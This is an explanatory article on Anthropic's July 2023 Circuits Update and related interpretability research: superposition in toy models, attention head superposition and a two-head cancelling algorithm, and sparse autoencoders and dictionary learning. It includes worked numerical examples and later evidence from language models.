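# Anthropic's July 2023 Circuits Update, attention head superposition and the early worries about dictionary learning

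## What the July 2023 update contains and the ideas it assumes

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) is a collection of three short research notes on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models, publishes its papers on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team also posts occasional "updates" there with early results and points too minor for a paper. It asks readers in the July update's introduction to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

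In the first note, "Finite Data Intermediate Regime", Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan return to a puzzle about memorization in a very small network, which Henighan, Carter and colleagues had left open in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). In the second, "What would be the most safety-relevant features in Language Models?", Olah and Jermyn list what they would most like to find inside language models. In the third, "Further investigation of our skip-trigram model", Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah re-examine the team's earlier example of "attention head superposition" and explain how a simplified version of that model works.

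The earlier example comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), which the team published on May 24, 2023. That update was longer than July's and contained eight research notes, including "Attention Head Superposition", by Jermyn, Olah and Henighan, and "Dictionary Learning Worries", in which Henighan and Olah set out doubts about the method the team was then preparing to use on real models. The July update followed up the note on attention heads but contained no note on dictionary learning. The site's own feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, dates the July update to July 18, 2023. The team published a full paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on October 4, in which it applied a form of dictionary learning to a small language model.

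The July notes therefore fall in the middle of a longer effort, and they assume familiarity with its vocabulary, most of which concerns superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem.

### Features and superposition

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of *m* numbers is a point in a space of *m* dimensions. If each number belongs to a single neuron, each neuron is one axis of that space. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of French text or of a curve in an image. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which may or may not lie along a neuron's axis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent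 words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this assumption as a sum. If feature *i* has direction *W*ᵢ and is present with strength *x*ᵢ, the activations are

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

They were less sure how to define a feature. They provisionally settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. They rejected "any function of the input" because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and "any property a human can understand" because a network might discover something in chemistry that nobody understands yet.

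A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If features have perpendicular directions, a later layer can read one feature by taking a dot product with its direction, and the other features contribute nothing. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, the read-outs for others change too.

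Three features in a plane are enough to see how this can work. Put their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

*W*₁ = (1, 0), *W*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *W*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the standard operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0. These are the correct strengths of all three features, recovered from only two activations.

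The network makes errors when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the read-outs after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers each at half its true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no features are present.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Giving two features their own perpendicular axes and dropping the third produces an average error of 0.05, more than ten times as large. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature. Sparsity, meaning that each feature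 is usually absent, makes superposition worthwhile. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) described the same trade-off in terms of space. If features combined freely, every combination would need its own place, but if most combinations almost never occur, they leave holes where a network can store other features.

Elhage and colleagues did not place the directions by hand as above. They trained toy models, very small networks on artificial data whose true structure the researchers know because they made it. Their main one compresses a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it, computing

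*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

where the columns of *W* are the feature directions and *b* is a set of adjustable offsets. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features on perpendicular axes and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best layout is the triangle above.

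There is far more to gain in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular, to within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language also seems to have very sparse features. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models had information about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably turn up far less than once in a million tokens. They said it was very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

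### A one-layer attention model

The July note on skip-trigrams is about a different part of the network, the attention heads. Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a transformer gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a score for how likely it is to come next, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head selects earlier positions and copies information from them to the current one.

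*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the simplest transformers that have attention. These models turn tokens into vectors, pass them through a single layer of attention heads, and turn the result into logits. They have none of the neuron layers that make up much of a full-sized model. If we ignore the effect of position, each head can be described by two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

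The first table is the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), which determines where the head attends. It holds a score for each pair of a present token and an earlier token. The softmax function converts the scores for all available positions into positive weights that sum to 1, so a head always attends to something, even if only to the present token. The second table is the OV circuit ("output" and "value"), which determines what the head writes. For each token the head might attend to, it lists how much that token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

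Heads in the same layer work in parallel, without seeing one another's output, and the model simply adds up what they write. For a present token B and a candidate next token C, this gives

logit(C) = direct(B, C) + Σₕ Σⱼ *a*ₕ(*j*) · OVₕ(*t*ⱼ, C)

Here *t*ⱼ is the token at position *j*, and *a*ₕ(*j*) is the weight that head *h* gives that position. The direct term involves no attention and captures only which tokens tend to follow B, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The rest is a sum over heads, so one head can reinforce or cancel another. If one head adds 3 to a token's logit and another subtracts 3, the logit is unchanged, although each head seems to have a strong effect when examined alone.

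Each term of the double sum involves three tokens: an earlier token A that the head attends to, the present token B that determines how strongly it attends, and the next token C whose logit changes. This pattern is a skip-trigram, written [A]…[B] → [C]. For example, in "keep … in" → "mind", a head at the token "in" attends back to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind". Many of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found were plain copying, in which C repeats A at a point where it could plausibly come next. Others reflected specific knowledge. For example, "K" some way after "Israel" predicts "nes", as part of the word "Knesset".

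Of the two tables, the QK circuit relates A to B and the OV circuit relates A to C, so neither relates all three. Elhage and colleagues compared this to writing a function *f*(A, B, C) as a product *f*₁(A, B) · *f*₂(A, C). Suppose a single head has to learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head then also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues called such cases bugs and often found them in trained models. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan built their May example of attention head superposition from skip-trigrams that conflict in this way.

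The 2021 analysis used tables of tokens partly because the team then had no way to extract features. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah restated both circuits in terms of features. For example, the OV circuit of a copying head maps a feature that detects some property X to a feature that makes the model produce X. The QK circuit still governs where a head attends, and the OV circuit still governs what it reads and writes.

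### Dictionary learning

If features lie along overlapping directions, a layer's individual neurons will be poor units of analysis, as researchers had been finding. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers can infer little about what the network is representing from the fact that such a neuron is active.

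The team's interest in the problem was partly practical. To argue that a model will never deliberately deceive, one would like to be able to go through all of its features, and superposition prevents this, because nobody has the list. Elhage and colleagues named three possible ways out in 2022:

- train models that have no superposition;
- take an ordinary model and find the feature directions afterwards;
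- combine the two, changing the model just enough to make its features easier to find.

The team expected the first approach to be feasible, but with the drawback that a model without superposition can represent fewer features with the same number of neurons. By October 2023 they had come to think that it would not work for language models, and Bricken and colleagues explained why with a small example. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic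 neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

The second way leaves the model as it is, so it cannot harm the model's performance. By May 2023 it was the team's main line of work, and its standard tool is dictionary learning. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for two matrices whose product gives it back:

A = SD

Each row of D, the dictionary, is the direction of one feature, a vector of length 1. Each row of S, the sparse code, lists how strongly each feature is present on one input, and most of its entries are zero. D has more rows than the layer has neurons because the method is meant to find more features than neurons, but this means that many different codes fit the same activations. In the triangle, the activations (1, 0) could come from feature 1 alone, with the code (1, 0, 0), or from the code (2, 1, 1),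 because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The sparsity requirement favors the first code because it has fewer nonzero entries.

That example is easy because its three directions are known beforehand. With a real layer, the researcher has only A and must find S and D together, without knowing how many features there are. In a toy model, the researcher can check the learned dictionary against the directions that were put in, but this check isn't possible in a language model because the true directions are unknown.

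## Attention head superposition and the two-head algorithm

In its May 2023 update, Anthropic extended the idea of superposition from neurons to attention heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reasoned that if a layer can store more features than it has neurons, a layer of attention heads may store more patterns of attention than it has heads. Each pattern would then be spread across several heads, and each head would contribute to several patterns. This would complicate research on attention, most of which studies individual heads.

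### The May 2023 example

The three researchers trained small one-layer transformers on artificial sequences. They drew the tokens uniformly at random, except that certain skip-trigrams turned up more often than chance, so these trigrams were all there was to learn. They concentrated on sets of trigrams that they called OV-incoherent, in which the earlier token is always the same but the right output depends on the present token. Two such trigrams are

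[0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]

They conflict in the same way as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so a single head that attends to the earlier token cannot get both right.

For example, suppose there are six tokens, numbered 0 to 5, every logit starts at zero, and a head can raise a logit by 10. A head attending to token 0 can do no better than raise the logits of tokens 4 and 5 equally. Each then gets a probability of just under one half, even though the present token determines which one is correct.

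The head could instead attend to the present token, writing one row for token 1, which raises 4, and another for token 2, which raises 5. But it would make these predictions even if token 0 had never appeared. Splitting its attention between the two positions does not help either, because a head's attention weights always sum to 1. When token 0 is missing, the present token gets a larger share, which strengthens the unwanted prediction.

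When there were more incompatible trigrams than heads, the trained models spread the trigrams across heads. In the published example, each trigram involved at least two heads. The team concluded that the model was storing these circuits in superposition across heads, and warned that examining a head alone can be misleading. They could read their wiring diagrams only for small numbers of trigrams, and they did not yet understand the algorithm the model had learned.

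### The algorithm

In Anthropic's July update, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that they understood the algorithm in a simpler two-head model. Two heads can fit a large number of OV-incoherent trigrams with zero loss. One head predicts as if token 0 had appeared, and the other cancels the prediction if it hasn't.

- Head 0 always attends to the present token. At token 1 it raises the logit of 4, and at token 2 it raises the logit of 5.
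- Head 1 attends to token 0 if that token is anywhere in the sequence, and otherwise to the present token. From token 0 it writes nothing. From the present token it writes the exact negative of what head 0 writes.

With six tokens and a boost of 10, this gives:

| Token 0 earlier? | Present token | Head 0 writes | Head 1 writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +10 to token 4 | nothing | token 4 has probability 0.9998 |
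| Yes | 2 | +10 to token 5 | nothing | token 5 has probability 0.9998 |
| No | 1 | +10 to token 4 | −10 to token 4 | every token has probability 1/6 |
| No | 2 | +10 to token 5 | −10 to token 5 | every token has probability 1/6 |

The figure of 0.9998 comes from the softmax. A logit of 10 has a weight of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,026, while the other five tokens each have a weight of 1, and 22,026 / 22,031 ≈ 0.9998. A large enough boost brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1. The uniform distribution in the last two rows is also correct, because the next token is random without token 0.

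Head 1 needs an "if … otherwise" rule, and competition between positions in the softmax provides it. Its QK circuit could score token 0 at 20, the present token at 10 and everything else at 0. In a short sequence, nearly all the attention then goes to token 0 if it is there, and otherwise to the present token. Thinking of a one-layer model as a list of separate skip-trigrams makes this easy to miss, because what head 1 does at the present token depends on whether token 0 is absent.

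Adding another trigram, such as [0]…[3] → [2], requires only a new row in each head's OV table. The two heads can therefore handle more trigrams until their tables reach capacity, which depends on the width of each head, not the number of heads. The algorithm has only two operations, a prediction and a conditional cancellation, and the model has a head for each. In May the team had found more units than heads because it counted every trigram as a separate unit. The algorithm also avoids the errors that superposition normally causes when several features are present at once.

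Conerly and colleagues added that in models trained on this task, the heads divide the trigrams between them instead of having two distinct roles. For example, head 0 could predict at token 1 and cancel at token 2, while head 1 does the reverse. Each head would then appear to have several unrelated functions, although every trigram would still go through the same two steps.

In the July 2023 Circuits Update, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. They didn't withdraw the hypothesis, and the practical warning from May still holds, since anyone who looked only at head 0 would conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1.

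### Counting the units

As this episode shows, researchers can mistake an algorithm they don't yet understand for superposition. Other toy tasks carry the same risk. Anthropic's January 2024 update refers readers to outside work on attention superposition by Larson and by Greenspan and Wynroe. Greenspan and Wynroe studied a task in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens, and it is easy to miscount even in a simplified version.

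Suppose a task has four signal tokens, a, b, c and d. Each sequence contains two different ones, and the model must name the pair. One sufficiently wide head can do the whole task, even though counting a separate rule for each of the six possible pairs would give six units. With full attention, a signal token would raise the logit of every pair it belongs to by 20. The head splits its attention equally between the two signal tokens in the sequence, so each adds 10. The right pair therefore ends at 20, the four pairs that share one token with it at 10, and the remaining pair at 0. This gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9998.

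People have used "attention superposition" to mean three different things. The first is distributed computation, in which several heads contribute to one computation. The second is polysemanticity, in which a head, like a polysemantic neuron, takes part in several unrelated computations. The third is superposition in the strict sense, which requires more computations than heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only in the third sense, for an attention layer that distributes its computations across a smaller number of heads. By that definition, the two-head algorithm is only distributed computation.

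In the January 2024 update, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly produced a toy model that meets the standard. They began with five "true" heads, each with its own fixed OV circuit, and generated random activations and a random attention pattern for each head. The target was the combined output of all five heads, passed through a ReLU. The model had to reproduce it with only two heads. It received the five true attention patterns and learned one matrix that mixed both these patterns and the five OV circuits down to two each.

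This is very close to the toy model of features described earlier. The mixing matrix gives each true head *i* an arrow *m*ᵢ in a plane. If *A*ᵢ is that head's attention pattern and *O*ᵢ its OV circuit, multiplying out the model's two heads gives

output = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*m*ᵢ · *m*ⱼ) *A*ᵢ*O*ⱼ, followed by the ReLU

In the terms with *i* = *j*, each attention pattern carries its own information, as intended. All the other terms are interference, in which one head's pattern carries another head's information, and their size depends on the overlap between the two arrows. When the team plotted the five arrows, the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They tended to see it only when the OV circuits were sparse, probably because most of the interference terms in the formula are then zero.

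Fitting five heads' worth of computation into two heads is superposition in the strict sense. However, the researchers fixed the number of true units in advance and let the model add and subtract ready-made attention patterns. A real head cannot do this because it has to produce a single pattern through its own softmax. The experiment shows that attention superposition can be worthwhile under favourable conditions, but not whether language models use it.

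### Evidence from language models

*Progress on Attention*, published by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in April 2025, described several attempts to find out. The team first trained a much wider attention layer to imitate a layer of the original model, hoping that each of its heads would be a single unit. Some heads looked interpretable, but the team could not get the method to train well.

The team had more success with multitoken transcoders. These approximate a layer's output with a large dictionary of features, as in dictionary learning, but each feature can move between positions. A feature activates at a source token, a weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns moves it to later tokens, and it adds its direction to the output there. The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, then trained a second version that limited each feature to one head.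 At equal error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many features active at once (L0). Its features also looked worse, more often linking unrelated tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. It is good evidence that many features do not fit inside one head. But they counted any feature spread across heads as being in superposition, and the two-head algorithm would also meet that criterion. A transcoder that can mix heads needs one feature for "token 1 predicts 4", carried by head 0's pattern minus head 1's. When token 0 is present, the difference at the present token is 1, and when it is absent, the difference is 0. A transcoder that allows one head per feature needs two features, one for the prediction and one for the cancellation, which doubles the L0 without any superposition in the strict sense.

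The same team also found signs that attention features extend across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the values that heads carry in layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. Induction heads continue repeated text, for example by promoting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. One dictionary for both layers needed roughly half the L0 of two separate dictionaries to reach the same error. This too may partly reflect duplication, since two layers that carry the same information can share a dictionary entry.

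In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how often attention units are spread over several heads. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, each writing along a single direction and only a few active at a time. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they used about 6,000 small heads in place of a layer's 12 original heads, with 64 active per token. For each small head, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of the contributions to it. Their main text says about 25% of the small heads were spread over several original heads, but their detailed results for Pythia-160M give about half, with a quarter coming from two original heads and another quarter from three or more.

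Either figure supports distributed computation. The number of units is harder to interpret, because the method uses many small heads with narrow outputs by design. An induction head can copy thousands of different tokens, so a method that allows each unit only one output direction has to split it into many units. One unit that He and colleagues examined promotes "you" when that word would continue a repeated phrase, and it came almost equally from two original induction heads. This looks more like two heads sharing one function than like superposition, in which the heads would perform more functions than there are heads.

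Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer, then split each of its weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices. They optimized these parts so that only a few would matter on any given input and the others could be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which 205 on average mattered at a given position. The method allowed a part to span several heads, and every query and key part in the second attention layer did.

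Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that weights spread over several heads are only indirect evidence of a shared computation, so they tested one such computation. They had found a query part and a key part that were active on nearly every token and interacted most strongly at short distances, in several heads at once. Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. The heads seemed to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, which suggests that the layer uses several heads to carry more information than one could. This is the clearest demonstration of distributed attention so far, although in a small model. The researchers did not claim that the layer performs more computations than it has heads.

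Work on a larger model also shows heads cooperating. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is essentially a sum over pairs of features, one at the present position and one at the earlier position. If the features have strengths *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, then

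score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ*k*ⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ

where *S*ᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. A large term in the sum shows which combination drew the head's attention. The researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and in another prompt whether it is red. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and a different group when it did not. Amplifying the output of a single one of these heads was enough to flip the model's answer, and combining several strengthened the effect. Each of these heads makes sense alone, so this is again a case of heads working together, with no sign that they are short of space.

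In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the converse in the same model, a single head that does several jobs. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one newline to a previous one. On a broad sample of text, the head also attended between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two pieces of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's activations for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, and few of the examples the researchers examined fell outside them. When they varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not anticipated.

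A head can have three unrelated behaviours without superposition, because it can write each behaviour's output in a different direction, and later layers can then distinguish them from this head alone. A neuron adds only one direction to the model's activations, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues had not determined whether their head writes its three behaviours in different directions.

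They suspect that some units of attention span several heads, but wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are examined together. They also do not know how often real heads use the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B", which July's cancelling head depends on. Their analysis takes one pair of positions at a time, so it cannot detect a rule that works through competition between positions.

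## Whether true features exist and whether dictionary learning finds them

Dictionary learning returns a dictionary even if a layer's activations are not sparse sums of feature directions, but the entries may then have little to do with how the network works. The first of the July 2023 notes, by Jermyn, Olah and Henighan, was about a toy model whose activations did not seem to be such sums.

### A possible counterexample

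In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan and colleagues trained a one-layer toy model on finite datasets of various sizes. Anthropic's July update describes the three regimes they found. With up to about 1,000 samples, the model memorized its training data, and with more than about 10,000, it learned the features that had generated the data. Between those sizes, the researchers could not tell what the model was doing.

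Memorization by itself is consistent with the theory. Each sample has only a few active features, so two samples in a small dataset rarely share any, and the model can treat a whole sample as one feature. Because only one sample is present at a time, even two dimensions can hold many samples. If *T* samples are spread evenly around a circle, the one that is present has a read-out of 1, and its nearest neighbours have read-outs of cos(2π/*T*). Subtracting cos(2π/*T*) from every read-out leaves the wrong ones at zero or below, so the ReLU sets them to zero, and the model can scale the right one back up to 1. With 1,000 samples, however, the right read-out is only about 0.00002 larger than its neighbours', so the model has to amplify the difference about 50,000 times, a solution that training may well not find.

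Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the puzzling regime was an optimization failure of this general kind, which they attributed to the model having few dimensions. They retrained it with various learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and found that the memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 samples. After that, the generalizing solution did better. Models trained on somewhat more than 10,000 samples had therefore generalized even though memorizing would have fit their training data better.

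The memorizing solution's training loss rises with the size of the dataset because there is more to memorize, while the generalizing solution's loss depends much less on dataset size. The lowest loss therefore follows the memorizing curve up to the crossover and the generalizing curve after it. Both curves are smooth, but their slopes differ where they cross, so the slope of the lowest loss jumps there. In physics, a jump like this characterizes a first-order phase transition.

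Memorization also changes before the crossover. Above about 1,000 samples, some samples share features and the model can no longer memorize each one exactly. Instead, it memorizes clusters of samples with shared features. The researchers saw samples arranged in triangles within these solutions.

They could describe all of this as linear features in superposition, so it was no longer a counterexample. But as the amount of data grows, the directions stand first for single samples, then for clusters, and then for the features that generated the data. Even a method that finds a network's directions perfectly might therefore return clusters of training examples. The note also covers only one low-dimensional toy model. It removed an objection to the theory without showing that language models consist of linear features.

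Some networks depart from that picture. In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Chen and Olah described a small language model they had trained to use very few neurons at a time. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns, and the model then predicted words such as "was". The same neuron fired strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model then predicted "acy". The neuron's meaning depended on how strongly it fired, and no other active neuron distinguished the two cases.

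One neuron can represent three features A, B and C in this way, by taking the values 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the model gives the three matching outputs the logits *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8:

| Feature present | *x* | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The right output always has the highest logit, even though all three features lie along the same direction. Chen and Olah had forced this model into extreme sparsity, so it is weak evidence of how common such codes are in ordinary models.

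### The worries of May 2023

Even if a network's features are linear, dictionary learning may not find them. In Anthropic's May 2023 update, Henighan and Olah wrote that good tools for dictionary learning already existed, but that researchers might want to solve a slightly different problem. They thought a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be better than a full dictionary-learning algorithm at finding only true features, but their SAEs had been fragile and sensitive to training settings. They also worried that correlated features, which tend to occur together, would be hard to separate with any of these methods.

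An SAE computes the code in one pass and then rebuilds the activations *x* from it:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x*̂ = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, *E* is a matrix of weights, and *b* and *c* are offsets. Training adjusts all of these except *f*, which the encoder computes for each input, to minimize

|*x* − *x*̂|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

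Henighan and Olah had in mind the SAE that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (2022). The three generated artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some were correlated. To their slight surprise, the SAE found almost exactly the right directions. They measured this by finding the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaging the similarities. The method worked over nearly a tenfold range of λ, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

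When λ was too small, the SAE could reach a low reconstruction error with the wrong features. When the Conjecture team applied the method to a small language model, the results looked different enough from the artificial case that they wanted to run more experiments before drawing conclusions.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing SAEs over iterative methods. The first was that SAEs could handle very large datasets, which the team considered essential. The second was that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. No known algorithm efficiently finds the sparsest code exactly in general, so the network is surely not doing this. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary neuron layer and should have roughly the same power as one.

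The triangle of three directions at 120 degrees shows the difference. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is *d*₁ + *d*₂, and dot products followed by a ReLU recover each feature at only half strength, (½, ½, 0). A solver that looks for the sparsest non-negative code returns the correct code, (1, 1, 0).

Better weights cannot fully fix this. Suppose the unit for feature 1 computes ReLU(*w* · *x* + *b*), and we want its output to be right for each feature alone and for every pair.

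1. It must output 1 for *d*₁, for *d*₁ + *d*₂ and for *d*₁ + *d*₃. Adding *d*₂ or *d*₃ must therefore leave the sum unchanged, so *w* · *d*₂ = 0 and *w* · *d*₃ = 0.
2. The three directions add up to zero, so *w* · *d*₁ = 0 too.
3. The output for *d*₁ is then ReLU(*b*), which must equal 1. But the output for *d*₂ alone is also ReLU(*b*), and that must equal 0.

No choice of *w* and *b* satisfies both conditions. A neuron in the network's next layer computes the same kind of function, so it cannot recover feature 1 exactly from the solver's code either, although a deeper network could get closer over several layers.

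An overlap of one half is also extreme. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a one-pass encoder can keep the average squared error to the order of ε², where ε is the largest overlap between two directions. A one-pass encoder therefore loses little accuracy if the directions are nearly perpendicular, as they can be in a large model.

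Tang and colleagues also offered an explanation for why SAEs are fragile. Suppose an SAE has two units to represent two features, and only the more strongly driven unit can fire. If unit 1 responds more strongly to both features, unit 2 never fires and receives no training signal. Unit 1's direction then settles at a weighted average of the two features. A better solution exists, but small training steps cannot reach it. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with such dead units by periodically resetting them to match data that the SAE represented poorly.

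### How to recognize a true feature

In May 2023, Bricken, Batson and colleagues proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. This definition would also supply a test for language models, where the true directions are unknown. They measured simplicity by the information needed to write down both the code and the dictionary. They sorted the entries of each matrix into 100 bins and added up how surprising each entry was, given how often its bin occurred. A code that is mostly zeros takes little information to write down, because each zero is common and adds little to the total.

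Encoding takes more information when the dictionary is too small, because each input needs many active entries, and when it is too large, because the extra directions add more to the encoding than they remove. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between information and reconstruction error occurred when the dictionary had exactly the true number of features. The team hoped to find the same pattern in real activations, where it would be significant evidence that real features exist.

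By October the team had stopped using total information as a guide because, on the language model, it did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the features were. A dictionary with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a much sparser one if its reconstruction error was low. The team relied instead on reading examples, checking how often features fired, measuring reconstruction error and studying toy models.

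The researchers had been similarly disappointed with networks that classify handwritten digits, as they reported in January 2024. Dictionary learning on networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer found what looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, and a template for 0 raised the probability of the answer 0. But they saw no point at which adding features stopped helping. A low error required either about as many features as training images or many features active at once. They could not rule out that the templates were just clusters of similar images, which is also what the toy model had memorized.

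*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, raised the deeper objection that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, suppose a layer represents colour by three strengths, for red, green and blue, and later layers use only those. If the data contain just fifty paint colours, a dictionary with one entry per paint reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser, with one active entry per input instead of three. But the network never uses features for individual paints.

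What features do inside the network is better evidence on this question than their sparsity. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. At high activation levels, the share was 98%. Even the neuron that best matched this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

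When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding the feature at a high value during generation also had effects that fit their interpretation. The SAE was trained without the model's outputs, so these results are independent evidence that the model uses the direction. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random starting point. Its dictionary contained a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

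However, Bricken and colleagues had chosen their detailed examples partly because they were easy to test, and both models had learned from the same data. They also did not claim to have settled whether models are fundamentally made of features. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter quoted a control from their paper, which applied dictionary learning to a model with random weights. This also produced many features for single tokens, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts. Some interpretable features evidently come from the data alone, so the interventions matter more than the readable labels.

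### Tests with known answers

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) returned to artificial data on a much larger scale and with more realistic structure. It placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features were correlated, and some could occur only when a more general one was present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

Matching pursuit, one of the methods they tested, has the kind of iterative encoder that worried the Anthropic team. It picks the direction that best matches the activations, subtracts their component along that direction, and repeats this on what is left. For *d*₁ + *d*₂ in the triangle, two steps give the coefficients (½, ¾, 0), four give about (0.88, 0.94, 0), and further steps approach the correct (1, 1, 0).

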